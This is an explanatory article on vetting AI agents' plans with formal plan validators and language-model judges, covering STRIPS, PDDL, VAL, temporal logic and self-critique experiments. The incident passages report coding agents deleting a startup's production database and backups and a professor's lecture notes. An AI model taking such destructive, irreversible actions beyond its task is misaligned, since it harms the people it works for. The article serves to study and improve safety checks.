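# Checking AI agents' plans with formal validators and language-model judges

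## What does it mean to vet an agent's plan?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as calling software tools, running commands on a computer or moving a robot. Its plan is the ordered series of steps it proposes to take, sometimes with branches ("if the parcel has already arrived, offer a return instead"). Vetting the plan means looking for faults in those steps, preferably while there is still time to change them. The two main ways to do this are to have a program test the plan against an explicit description of the world and a set of written rules, or to have a language model read the plan and judge it.

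*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, defines the task formally (LLM stands for large language model). A plan is a finite sequence π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where each aᵢ is an action that the agent has the tools to perform. A rule is a formula φ, and the checker must determine whether π ⊨ φ, read "π satisfies φ". Most of the difficulty is in getting to this notation, because somebody has to write φ and an agent's plan often starts out as a few lines of English.

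### A shop assistant, a kitchen robot, and steps that nobody can take back

Customer service is a good first case because the tools are few and the rules are written down. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, about a dozen tools for reading and changing it, and a policy document for the agent to follow. A second language model plays the customer.

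Say the customer wants a different size of T-shirt and a different colour of water bottle in an order that is still pending. A good plan would be to confirm who the customer is, fetch the order, check its status, look up which variants are in stock, read the changes back, wait for a yes, and then call the modification tool once with both items. Both changes have to go in one call because the shop's policy lets the agent change the items in an order only once, after which it can neither modify nor cancel that order. If the agent swaps the T-shirt and then asks whether there is anything else, it can no longer change the bottle.

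The benchmark has since gained a telecom domain. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that the customer in this domain, like the agent, has tools, so part of the agent's plan is to talk the customer through steps on their own phone.

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes a kitchen robot with a fixed set of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the can", which a language model combines into plans. Asked for a can of cola, the robot should find the can, pick it up and bring it over. But if someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model on its own may suggest using a vacuum cleaner. That would be a reasonable suggestion for a person, but the robot can't follow it if the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner or if it never learned to operate one.

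A bad plan would matter less if someone could always reverse it. Dantas and colleagues list some effects that nobody can reliably reverse: a misconfigured software deployment, a wrong medication recommendation, an unauthorised payment, a collision. Often, though, it is the surroundings that decide whether an action is reversible. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, together with its backups. It took one call to the hosting company's interface and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The founder put much of the blame on the set-up. As TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* relays his account, the interface asked for no confirmation, and the backups sat on the same volume as the live data. (The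 loss was not final: the hosting company's chief executive later helped to restore data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).)

In November 2026 an agent assigned to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the files were recovered only because Dropbox kept old versions that the agent could not reach. The step "delete the folder" can be a nuisance or a disaster depending on the set-up, and the text of the plan may not show which.

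### The two kinds of check

A plan validator is a program that tests a plan mechanically. It needs the plan, the goal and a domain model, which is an explicit description of the possible states of the world and of what each action requires (its preconditions) and changes (its effects). In the mock shop, the precondition for cancelling an order is that the order is pending, and the effect is that it becomes cancelled. The validator may also take specifications, which are rules in a formal language that every plan must obey, such as a rule that the customer must say yes before any change to the database. It then works through the plan and either passes it or reports a fault. The usual reason for relying on a validator, given in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022), is that it should be simple enough to inspect, and so less likely to contain mistakes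 than the much larger system that produced the plan.

An LLM judge is a language model that is asked whether a plan or an action is correct, safe or permitted. It reads the text of the task, the plan, perhaps the policy document, and a question such as "does any step break the policy?", so nobody has to write a domain model first. It can also use what it learned in training about shops, kitchens and people to flag a step that no rule mentions. However, it produces its verdict by the same sort of process that produced the plan. It may explain the verdict, but the explanation is not a proof that someone else could check line by line, and experiments are needed to find out how far the verdict can be relied on.

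Either check can make a false acceptance, which passes a faulty plan, or a false rejection, which refuses a good one. The two errors rarely do equal harm. If a check wrongly passes a deletion, a company may lose its data, while wrongly refusing a refund leaves a customer waiting for money the shop owes.

A checker is sound if everything it accepts is correct relative to its model and its rules. Soundness doesn't limit false rejections, so a checker that rejects every plan is sound. The guarantee also depends on the model and rules chosen. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *VAL*, point out that even planners with soundness proofs can disagree about what counts as a correct plan, because each proof depends on how its authors interpreted the planning language.

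Formalisation is the work of translating natural language into a domain model, a specification or a formal version of a plan. The airline policy in τ-bench includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," but it also lets all passengers, including those in basic economy, pay to change cabins on the same flights. A translator who missed the second provision might write a rule against any change to a basic economy reservation. A validator using that rule would be sound relative to it, but would reject a legitimate upgrade because the rule misstates the airline's policy.

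### Can it be done, does it work, and is it all right?

"Is this a good plan?" combines three questions that a check may answer separately. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual for a planning language, uses an old example that helps to distinguish them. A dictionary and a briefcase with a paycheck inside are at home. The goal is to have the briefcase and the dictionary at the office and the paycheck still at home. Moving the briefcase moves everything in it.

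One question is whether the plan can be carried out. A plan that begins by moving the briefcase from the office to the house can't be, because the briefcase isn't at the office. Another is whether the plan reaches the goal. Putting the dictionary in the briefcase and taking the briefcase to work is possible, but it fails the goal because the paycheck goes along too. Taking the paycheck out first fixes this. A separate question, which the briefcase model doesn't address, is whether the plan is acceptable to the people it affects. If the dictionary belongs to a housemate who has a translation exam that afternoon, the repaired plan is still possible and still reaches the stated goal, but the housemate would have every right to object.

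Ahn and colleagues built a robot system that scores each possible next step on whether it is useful and whether the robot can do it. For each skill, a language model estimates the probability that the skill is a useful next step for the instruction. A separate function, learned from the robot's attempts, estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state. The system multiplies the two probabilities and picks the skill with the highest product. "Pick up the apple" may score well with the language model, but the product will be low if no apple is in view. Across 101 tasks, adding the second probability nearly doubled performance over versions without it.

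The customer-service tests show the other boundary. Some of the mock shop's rules are in the tools themselves: an agent that tries to charge a card missing from the customer's profile gets an error message. Success is a separate matter, which Yao and colleagues settle by comparing the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct outcome, along with any facts the agent had to tell the customer. Neither test covers the whole policy. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't check whether the passenger is entitled to cancel, so a forbidden cancellation goes through like any other. And Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can return the right item without first asking the customer to confirm, which the policy forbids, and still get full marks. (The comparison errs in the other direction too. *J-tau* reports that the benchmark still contains unsolvable tasks, and others with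 more than one possible answer, where an agent can fail through no fault of its own.)

Specifications let a program test part of whether a plan is acceptable. "Get a yes before changing the database" is easy to write down, but written rules don't settle every case. On a plain reading of the airline policy, a passenger could upgrade a basic economy booking to economy, which the policy allows, and then change the flights, which it allows for economy. Every step complies, yet the passenger ends up with the change that the basic economy rule was meant to prevent. The policy doesn't settle whether this is a loophole or a service the airline is happy to sell. Howey and colleagues describe a similar limit in planning generally. In many real cases only people can draw up the initial plan, sometimes because no planning language can express the goals, which may be "technical, political, ambiguous,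 prioritized, secretive or changeable". If a planning language can describe at least the essentials of such a plan, their validator can still check whether it is executable.

### Before, during or after

The timing of a check limits what it can prevent. A reviewer who checks the whole plan beforehand can reject or repair it before anything irreversible happens. This is also the only option that reliably catches faults in how steps combine, such as the T-shirt that goes through alone and locks the order. But it requires a complete plan, which some agents don't have. A customer-service agent doesn't know what the customer will say next. The kitchen robot never has a complete plan. It chooses one skill, carries it out, looks at the new state and chooses again until the language model chooses "done". A plan can include branches for different outcomes, but only for those someone has foreseen.

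A runtime monitor checks each action just before the agent carries it out. This suits agents that plan as they go, and the monitor can use the actual state of the world instead of a forecast. It can stop a forbidden deletion at the last moment. But as Dantas and colleagues note, it can't verify actions the agent has not yet produced. The shop's policy requires the agent to collect every change before it calls the modification tool, but the call that swaps the T-shirt looks the same whether or not the customer wants other changes, so a monitor that checks only that call allows it. By the time the customer mentions the bottle, the agent has already made the call.

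An audit examines the record after the task is over. It has the most evidence because nothing remains to predict, and it can lead to better rules or training. But it can't prevent the harm it finds, which in the PocketOS case was done in nine seconds, before an audit could start.

Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies, of which 15 cover checks made before execution, 8 cover checks at runtime and 6 cover checks afterwards. The rest are not tied to a particular moment. The counts are rough because a repeat search found ten eligible papers that the first had missed. The survey adds that most of the methods used before execution need a finite workflow that someone has defined in advance.

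### From planning competitions to language models

Formal plan checking is older than language models. In 1998 a committee under Drew McDermott of Yale wrote PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that entrants in a planning competition could work on the same problems. The committee wanted the language to express only the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, without any advice on how to find a plan. One file describes the domain, and a problem adds a starting situation and a goal. A solution is a series of actions that is feasible from the starting situation and leaves the goal true at the end, which covers the first two of the three questions above. The release included a small checker that returned yes if it could verify a solution.

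The 1998 manual also addressed acceptability in a limited way, by allowing "safety constraints". Its example is a software agent that must not delete files without a copy on tape. A plan could break such a constraint along the way as long as the constraint held again by the end, so an agent that stopped halfway could leave it broken. The rule would not have protected PocketOS unless someone had also written into the domain model that deleting the volume deletes the backups. Fahiem Bacchus cut the language down to a subset for the 2000 contest. Safety constraints were among the unused features left out, according to *PDDL papers*, a list kept by ICAPS, the planning field's conference series.

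Plan validators developed alongside the planning competitions. McDermott's simple tool accepted only plans whose steps came one at a time. For the 2002 contest, Maria Fox and Derek Long extended PDDL with numbers and with actions that take time and can overlap, which made it much harder to define a valid plan. Howey and Long (2003) recall in *Validating plans with continuous effects* that the entrants produced more than 5,000 plans, far too many to check by hand. VAL, the validator built to check these plans, also gave competitors a working definition of the language, because anyone unsure of a rule could test a plan and see whether VAL accepted it.

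Language models were first used to make plans, and later to judge them. In 2022, Ahn and colleagues used one to direct a robot. In the same year Constitutional AI, a training method, used a model's feedback to teach another model to follow written principles, and in 2023 Self-Refine had a model criticise and revise its own output. By 2025 researchers were using language models to judge plans for household tasks, step by step. Language-model planners write in ordinary language and seldom come with a domain model, so the validators used in planning competitions can't check their plans until someone supplies one.

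## What does a plan validator check, and what does it guarantee?

Once somebody has written a domain model for the agent's task, a validator checks a plan by simulating it, one step at a time.

Most validators build on a definition of a valid plan from STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971. (The name now also refers to the simple planning language that it used.) A state s is a set of facts: those in the set are true and all others are false. Each action a comes with three sets of facts. Its preconditions are pre(a), the facts it makes true are add(a), and the facts it makes false are del(a). The rest of the definition is short:

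- The agent may take action a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that the state contains every precondition.
- The next state is (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). In words, remove the facts that a makes false, then put in the facts that it makes true.
- A plan is valid if the agent may take each step in the state that the earlier steps produce, and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

Small choices in this definition, such as whether an action deletes or adds facts first, can change the verdict. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) also delete facts before adding any. If a robot "moves" from the kitchen to the kitchen, the action deletes the fact that the robot is in the kitchen and then restores it. In the opposite order, the fact would end up deleted, and the robot would have no location. In *The Computational Complexity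 of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) uses the opposite order but forbids actions that add and delete the same fact, so the results agree.

More importantly, Bylander's definition differs from the one above by letting a plan continue when an action's preconditions don't hold, treating the action as having no effect. This is convenient in a proof, but a validator for agents should reject the plan, because actually attempting a forbidden step may do damage.

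### A database migration, state by state

A company wants to change the layout, or schema, of its website's database. A service reads and writes the database, and an agent has four actions. Migrating to the new schema requires a backup and a stopped service.

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| back up | nothing | backup | nothing |
| stop service | running | stopped | running |
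| migrate | backup, stopped | new schema | old schema |
| start service | stopped | running | stopped |

At the outset the service is running on the old schema. The goal is to have it running on the new one. Here is what a validator computes for the plan "back up, stop service, migrate, start service":

| Step | Missing preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | | running, old schema |
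| back up | none | running, old schema, backup |
| stop service | none | stopped, old schema, backup |
| migrate | none | stopped, new schema, backup |
| start service | none | running, new schema, backup |

The last state contains "running" and "new schema", so the plan is valid. The leftover backup doesn't affect validity, since the goal doesn't mention it.

The plan "stop service, migrate, back up, start service" fails at its second step. After the first step the state is {stopped, old schema}, but migrate requires both "stopped" and "backup", so "backup" is missing. The validator rejects the plan there and can report both the step and the missing fact. Someone skimming the plan might well approve it, because it does include a backup.

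A plan can also fail when every step is valid. If the agent backs up, stops the service, migrates and finishes without restarting the service, every precondition holds, but the final state lacks "running" and the website stays down.

With four actions there are 4⁴ = 256 possible four-step plans, and two of them are valid. One makes the backup while the service is running, and the other stops the service first. Most engineers would prefer the second, because the first plan's backup will miss any orders that customers place between the backup and the stop. The model has no fact about how complete a backup is, so a validator using it accepts both plans.

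### Why checking is cheap and planning is hard

Checking each step of a plan takes a few look-ups and a small update. If every action mentions at most ten facts, a plan of a thousand steps needs about ten thousand look-ups, which a computer does almost instantly. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) explains that a program can validate plans by simulating their execution because plans are finite.

Finding a plan can be much harder than checking one. A model with n facts has up to 2ⁿ states, so one with 50 facts can have more than a quadrillion. Good search methods avoid most of these states on many problems, but Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and computer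 scientists generally assume that no method solves all of them quickly.

The first of the two parts of Bylander's proof shows that planning needs only modest memory. To check whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every state as a halfway point and check each half the same way, with N/2 steps. It keeps halving until single steps remain. At any moment it has to store only the current chain of halfway points, whose length grows with the logarithm of N.

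Bylander shows that planning is as hard as any problem in the class by translating computations into planning problems. The facts record the symbol on each square of a machine's tape and which square the machine is reading. Three actions reproduce each move of the machine. The first combines the current symbol and position into a single fact, the second rewrites the symbol, and the third moves to the next square. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts its input. A fast method for all planning problems would therefore give a fast method for every computation with limited memory.

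Each of these actions has at most two preconditions and two effects, so keeping actions simple doesn't help much. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, are still working on the case of one precondition and one effect, which is at least NP-hard. According to *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025), the result also covers whether a plan exists within a given budget. Planning becomes easy if actions have no preconditions, but then no rule could require a backup for a migration.

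These are worst cases, and Bylander cites earlier work showing that most problems drawn from certain distributions can be solved efficiently. But validators are attractive for language-model agents because checking a plan can be easier than finding one. The check takes the same amount of computation whether the agent found its plan by search, imitation or luck.

Checking a plan is fast relative to its length, but the shortest plan for a problem with n facts can have nearly 2ⁿ steps. This is unlikely to matter for an agent whose plans have a few dozen steps. Also, rejecting one plan doesn't show that the task is impossible. If an agent reports that no plan exists, a validator has nothing to simulate, so confirming the report requires a certificate of unsolvability, the subject of *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025).

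### How VAL handles time and quantities

VAL, the validator from the 2002 planning competition, performs this kind of simulation for plans in PDDL. In its simplest mode it reports only that a plan has failed. Howey and colleagues added a more useful option that identifies which facts made a precondition fail. If the precondition is "A and B", VAL lists whichever parts are false, and if it is "A or B", VAL reports that making either one true would be enough.

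For the faulty migration plan, the advice would be to make "backup" true before the second step. It doesn't specify how, because working that out is, in the worst case, as hard as planning from scratch. When only one action could supply the missing fact, as here, Howey and colleagues' system makes the repair itself, but it lets a person choose if there are several.

Migrations take time, and other actions can happen while they run. PDDL2.1, the version of the language that VAL implements, lets an action have a duration, with conditions that must hold at its start, at its end or throughout. VAL replaces such an action with a start event, an end event and a series of checks in between. Suppose the migration runs from minute 10 to minute 50 and the service must stay stopped throughout. If the plan restarts the service at minute 30, VAL rejects it. A validator that checked only the order of the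 steps would accept the plan, because the migration starts before the service does.

When two events happen at the same instant, the validator also checks that neither changes a fact the other requires and that neither adds a fact the other deletes. If a backup ends at minute 10 and the migration starts at exactly minute 10, the plan breaks this rule, because the end of the backup changes a fact that the migration requires. The migration has to start after a gap, and VAL takes the minimum gap as a setting. According to *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, too large a value makes VAL reject good plans. The paper's own validator uses exact fractions and accepts any gap greater than zero.

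Fox and Long also had to decide how to treat actions that a plan starts for their immediate effect. For example, someone who strikes a match for the flame may not care when it burns out. They chose to count a plan as valid only if it includes the end of every action it starts, because the end of an action can disrupt something else.

The simulation can easily include quantities that change in jumps, such as free disk space. A precondition can require more free space than the backup will use, and the backup then reduces the free space. Continuous change is harder to simulate. Howey and colleagues used VAL in planning operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charged from sunlight while the lander's activities drained it. The charge had to stay above a minimum at every moment, and a system of differential equations described its level.

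Howey and colleagues give the example of a plan that requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for all times t between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, so checking only the two ends would miss that it equals −1 at t = 1. To catch such violations reliably, a validator has to determine whether the curve crosses zero anywhere in the interval, and there is no dependable general method for complicated curves. VAL therefore restricts what a domain model may contain. In 2004 it could handle polynomials and some exponential functions, and its developers were experimenting with numerical approximations for the rest.

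### Mistakes in the validator

All this makes VAL fairly complicated, which makes bugs more likely. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL sometimes confused different facts. If an action required P(OA, OB), VAL would treat P(O, AOB) as meeting the requirement, because both read POAOB without the punctuation. They used this to construct faulty plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions, such as "back up" in the example above, and it crashed on 111 of the competition problems they tried.

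The two wrong verdicts didn't show up on the competition problems, which is some reason not to rely on testing alone. Abdulaziz and Lammich instead defined a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs, and proved that their validator accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan meets that definition. This rules out both false acceptances and false rejections, relative to the model.

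It also leaves people with less to inspect. Applying an action takes 3 lines in their definition and 75 in VAL's code, though they call the comparison only indicative because the programs support different features. The verified validator was about as fast as VAL. In most of the competition domains, it checked every plan in at most 0.05 seconds, and the slowest check took five seconds.

The later version for plans with durations, from *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, gave the same verdict as VAL in every test and never took more than a second. Neither proof covers the parser, which reads the PDDL files, so a misread file could still lead to a wrong verdict. A proof also can't show that the definition is the right one. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved some sanity checks about their definition, such as that carrying out a well-typed plan never produces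 a malformed state, but people still have to read the definition and agree with it.

### Rules about the order of events

Preconditions and goals describe single moments. To prefer the plan that stops the service before backing up, the company needs a rule about the whole sequence. Temporal logic is a language for such rules. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, study a version for sequences that end, as plans do, and Dantas and colleagues adopt it in their definition of a safe plan. Alongside "and", "or" and "not" (¬), it has operators for "at the next moment", "eventually" (◇), "always" (□) and "until" (U). The company's rule is:

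(¬backup) U stopped

φ U ψ is true of a sequence of states if ψ holds in some state and φ holds in every state before it. So the rule requires the service to be stopped at some point, with no backup before then. The plan that stops the service first satisfies the rule, but the plan that backs up first violates it because "backup" is true in the state just before the service is stopped.

Checking one plan against a rule like this still takes little computation. A program can work backwards from the last state, because "φ until ψ" is true at a given moment if ψ is true then, or if φ is true then and "φ until ψ" is true at the next moment. The program needs only one pass over the states for each part of the formula.

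Writing the rule correctly is harder. The formula above also rejects a plan that only makes a routine backup and never stops the service, which the company may not have intended. Experts also make mistakes when they put "until" into words. De Giacomo and Vardi's informal explanation swaps the two conditions it connects, although their formal definition has them in the right order.

Some formulas also change meaning when the sequence is finite. For software that runs forever, □◇running means that the service keeps coming back up. De Giacomo and Vardi show that in a plan that ends, a formula of this form constrains only the last state, so the service could be down for most of the plan. A rule that every stop must lead to a restart, □(stopped → ◇running), keeps its usual meaning.

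This logic also can't express some rules, because it describes what happens in a sequence, not what could have happened. "The agent must always be able to restore the backup" is a rule about possibilities, including ones the plan never uses. To express it, the company would need a branching-time logic, in which formulas can refer to alternative futures.

### Checking many plans at once

A validator simulates one plan. A model checker is a program that explores a model to answer wider questions, such as those about a plan with branches or about what an agent could do with a given set of tools. Katoen's *Introduction to Model Checking* describes the method as a systematic check of a property in all states, and says it works if the system has a finite model of its behaviour.

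In the migration example, the agent can reach only six states, and none of them combines the new schema with a missing backup. So the model checker can report that no plan, however long, will leave this database migrated without a backup. Suppose the company then gives the agent a fifth action, "clean up", which deletes the backup to save space. The property is now false, and the model checker can return a counterexample: back up, stop service, migrate, clean up. Someone then has to decide whether the tool, the model or the property is at fault.

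The drawback is the number of states, which can double with every extra fact in a model. A plan with ten independent yes-or-no branches in a row has 1,024 possible runs. If the program runs out of memory, Katoen advises reducing the model and trying again, though a smaller model leaves out more detail.

Another approach translates the question into logical constraints and gives them to a solver, a program that decides whether they can all be satisfied. For four-step migration plans, the translation needs one yes-or-no variable for each fact at each of five moments and one for each action at each of four steps, for a total of 41. The constraints state that if an action happens at a step, its preconditions hold before it and its effects hold after it. They also state that exactly one action happens at each step, and that the initial state and goal hold. Further constraints must state that nothing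 else changes. Without them, the solver could accept a solution in which the backup exists even though no action created it.

If all four actions are filled in, the solver only has to work out their consequences, and the constraints are satisfiable exactly when the plan is valid. The solver is useful because it can also fill in parts that are left unspecified. If asked for a valid plan that breaks the stop-first rule, it would return the one that backs up first. If nobody knows whether the service is running, the solver can look for a starting state in which a given plan fails. It would find one for both valid plans above, because the step "stop service" requires a running service and can't be taken if the service is already stopped.

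A translation of this kind covers a fixed number of steps, so finding no violation in the first four steps does not rule out one at the fifth. It also adds code that has to be trusted. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* objects to an earlier method that validated plans by translating them into temporal logic, because a mistake in the translation or the model checker could produce a wrong verdict. Formal proof can help here too, and *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) applied Isabelle/HOL to planning with SAT solvers.

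### What a pass guarantees

A plan that passes a correctly working validator will reach the goal without breaking a rule, provided that the initial state and domain model are accurate, the goal and rules express what people meant, and the agent executes the plan as written.

A validator can't establish any of these four conditions by itself, because each depends on whether a file matches something outside it. It can only find some of the mistakes that show up within the files. For plain STRIPS plans, soundness and speed are largely solved, and the remaining risk is that one of these conditions doesn't hold. Across the wider field, Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was sound, complete (accepting every correct plan) and scalable while also preserving the meaning of the requirements and the agent's usefulness.

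A validator assumes that the description of the initial state is true. Anything missing from the description counts as false, so leaving out a true fact is also an error. The validator can catch a misspelt fact if the planning model doesn't declare that spelling, but it can't check whether last night's backup is readable. A separate program could query the real system, for example by test-restoring the backup, but the result may be out of date by the time the agent acts.

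**The domain model is faithful.** The formula for the next state carries over every fact that the action's listed effects don't change. This frame assumption makes simulation possible, but it also means that the validator ignores any effect missing from the model, such as the orders that arrive between the backup and the stop. According to RWTH Aachen's *Quest for correctness*, a lecture on model checking, such verification is "only as good as the model of the system". A model checker can look for absurdities, such as a reachable state in which the service is both running and stopped, but even if it finds none, the model may still be wrong about the actual database.

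**A validator assumes that the goal and rules express what people meant.** A solver can detect that two rules contradict each other, or that no plan could satisfy a rule. But the migration's goal is only that the service runs on the new schema, so a migration that emptied every table would meet it. The files contain no contradiction for a program to find, so someone who knows what the database is for has to notice that the goal doesn't require keeping the data.

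A validator cannot tell before execution whether the agent will follow the plan as written. A language-model agent may retry a failed command, skip a step or run it on the wrong server. After execution, the validator can replay a log of the agent's actions and apply the same definition of validity, provided that the log is accurate.

With timed plans, even a well-behaved agent can't meet this condition exactly, because no clock is perfectly precise. Fox and Long discuss a stricter test that would accept a plan only if it also worked with all slightly different timings, but that test is intractable. They settled for a fixed tolerance, arguing that the model only approximates the world.

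## How well do language models judge plans that have a checkable answer?

Plan validators are also useful for testing LLM judges. Where a domain model exists, a validator can determine whether a plan is valid, so researchers can count how often a judge accepts an invalid plan or rejects a valid one. The judge isn't needed in these cases, since the validator is more reliable and takes less compute. But the judge's error rates give some idea of how far to trust it with plans that no validator can check.

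Most of the experiments use Blocksworld, a toy domain in which a robot hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. The hand can pick up a block from the table, for example, only if the hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

### GPT-4 as a judge of its own plans

In 2023 many researchers hoped that language models could improve their own answers by criticising them. One argument was that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as it is for STRIPS plans. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, tested the idea with OpenAI's GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan and then, given the rules of the domain in a separate prompt, judged whether the plan was correct. If it judged the plan incorrect, it received its criticism along with a request for a new plan,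 for up to 15 rounds. VAL then checked the final plan.

GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 problems in a single attempt and 55 with a loop in which it judged its own plans. When VAL, a formal validator, was the judge instead, the loop solved 88. Of the 100 final plans from the self-checking loop, 45 were invalid, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of those as valid. It had rejected only one of the 55 valid plans.

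GPT-4's 84% acceptance rate for faulty plans comes from a skewed sample, because it counts only the final plan for each problem. The loop ends as soon as GPT-4 accepts a plan, so nearly all the final plans are ones it accepted. The loop averaged 3.48 rounds per problem, or about 348 plans in total, and GPT-4 accepted 92 of them. If all its earlier rejections were correct, it accepted only about 13% of the faulty plans it judged. For someone using the loop, the more relevant figure is the share of approved plans that were invalid, which was 41% (38 of 92).

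*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) repeated the comparison in four domains and measured GPT-4's two kinds of error on at least 500 proposed solutions in each. Two of the domains were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but misleading names (putting a block down becomes "succumb"). The others were graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24.

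| Domain | Solved in one attempt | Solved with GPT-4 as judge | Solved with a sound program as judge | Faulty solutions GPT-4 accepted | Valid solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 25 of 382 (7%) | 113 of 118 (96%) |
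| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 320 of 3,071 (10%) | 213 of 1,029 (21%) |

Outside Blocksworld, self-checking did worse than a single guess. The judge rejected correct answers, and the loop then moved on to worse ones. A sound checker that also accepts every valid answer avoids this problem because the loop stops at the first correct answer.

The table also shows why a single accuracy figure is a poor summary. GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were right 79.6% of the time, which sounds respectable. But 397 of the 500 plans were invalid, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 79.4%. (For ordinary Blocksworld, the published figures don't quite fit together: the two error counts imply 412 correct verdicts out of 500, but the paper gives 359.)

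The judge's explanations were unreliable too. In the planning domains, GPT-4 often misjudged whether a precondition held. On a set of Game of 24 expressions that all equalled 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes got the arithmetic right but still gave the wrong verdict.

Even accurate criticism helped less than one might expect. Stechly and colleagues also gave GPT-4 each Blocksworld problem up to 25 times without feedback, stopping when VAL accepted a plan, and it solved 72% of the problems. Most of the improvement over a single guess therefore came from making many guesses and using a checker to identify a correct one. They recommended using sound programs to check plans where possible, an arrangement they call LLM-Modulo.

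They also objected to the argument that checking should be easier. They wrote that it is easier for a program that computes the answer, but that computational difficulty should be largely irrelevant to a language model if it works more by retrieving something similar from its training data. The results on Mystery Blocksworld fit this view. Renaming the actions doesn't change a validator's verdicts, but GPT-4 went from rejecting 15% of valid plans to rejecting almost all of them.

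### Making the judge work through every step

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results at Google DeepMind, largely by changing the prompt. Their judge receives the PDDL domain definition and three instructions to follow for every action in the plan:

1. Look up the action's preconditions.
2. Check whether they hold.
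3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The prompt tells the model not to skip steps and to give one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the plan doesn't reach the goal. In effect, the model has to write out the simulation a validator would run. In one published trace, a plan puts block 3 on block 2 at step 6 and tries to pick up block 2 at step 9. The judge has already noted that block 3 is on block 2, so it finds the unmet precondition and rejects the plan.

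Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks in a single attempt. When it also judged its own plans, for up to ten rounds, it solved 85.5%, and taking the majority of five verdicts in each round raised this to 89.3%. With the validator VAL as the judge, it solved 91.5%, which is within the margin of error of the 89.3% result. On a set of delivery problems, self-checking raised its success rate from 60.7% to 93.2%, compared with 95.0% with VAL.

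Bohnet and colleagues tested which parts of the prompt mattered by removing them in turn, using 1,000 slightly larger problems with three to seven blocks. First attempts solved 55% to 57% of these.

| What the judge received | Problems solved after self-checking |
|---|---|
| Domain definition, three instructions and worked examples, with a majority of five verdicts | 84.6% |
| The same, with a single verdict | 79.7% |
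| No worked examples | 79.5% |
| No domain definition either | 74.4% |
| No three-part instructions either, but still told to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Told only to verify the plan by reasoning step by step | 57.5% |

With the last of these prompts, self-checking is almost useless, much as it was in the earlier experiments. The worked examples hardly matter.

Voting helped because nearly all the judge's mistakes were false acceptances. A tied vote counts as a rejection, so with two verdicts a plan passes only if both are favourable. Two verdicts did as well as five (84.5%), presumably because the second verdict catches some of the false acceptances and seldom blocks a good plan.

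The gap between self-checking and a perfect checker is wider on these larger problems. Without voting, self-checking solved 79.5% of a separate test set, against 92.7% with VAL. Success rates also understate the difference for anyone who relies on the verdict, because the model approves some of its failed plans, while VAL rejects them all and so shows the user which problems remain unsolved.

Differences in prompts may explain some of the disagreement with the earlier work. Bohnet and colleagues tried the older self-checking templates on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With problems in PDDL, the plain template raised success from 40.3% to 47.3%, and a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised it from 39.2% to 65.0%. With the same problems in English, the gains were smaller, from 18.5% to 19.2% and from 20.3% to 29.7%. The gains therefore depended on the notation as well as the prompt, and agents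 may benefit less because they usually plan in English.

The benefit of self-checking also depends on the model. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller problems and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%, but it did not help the smaller Gemma 2 27B on Blocksworld. The paper came out in December 2025, but these models date from 2024.

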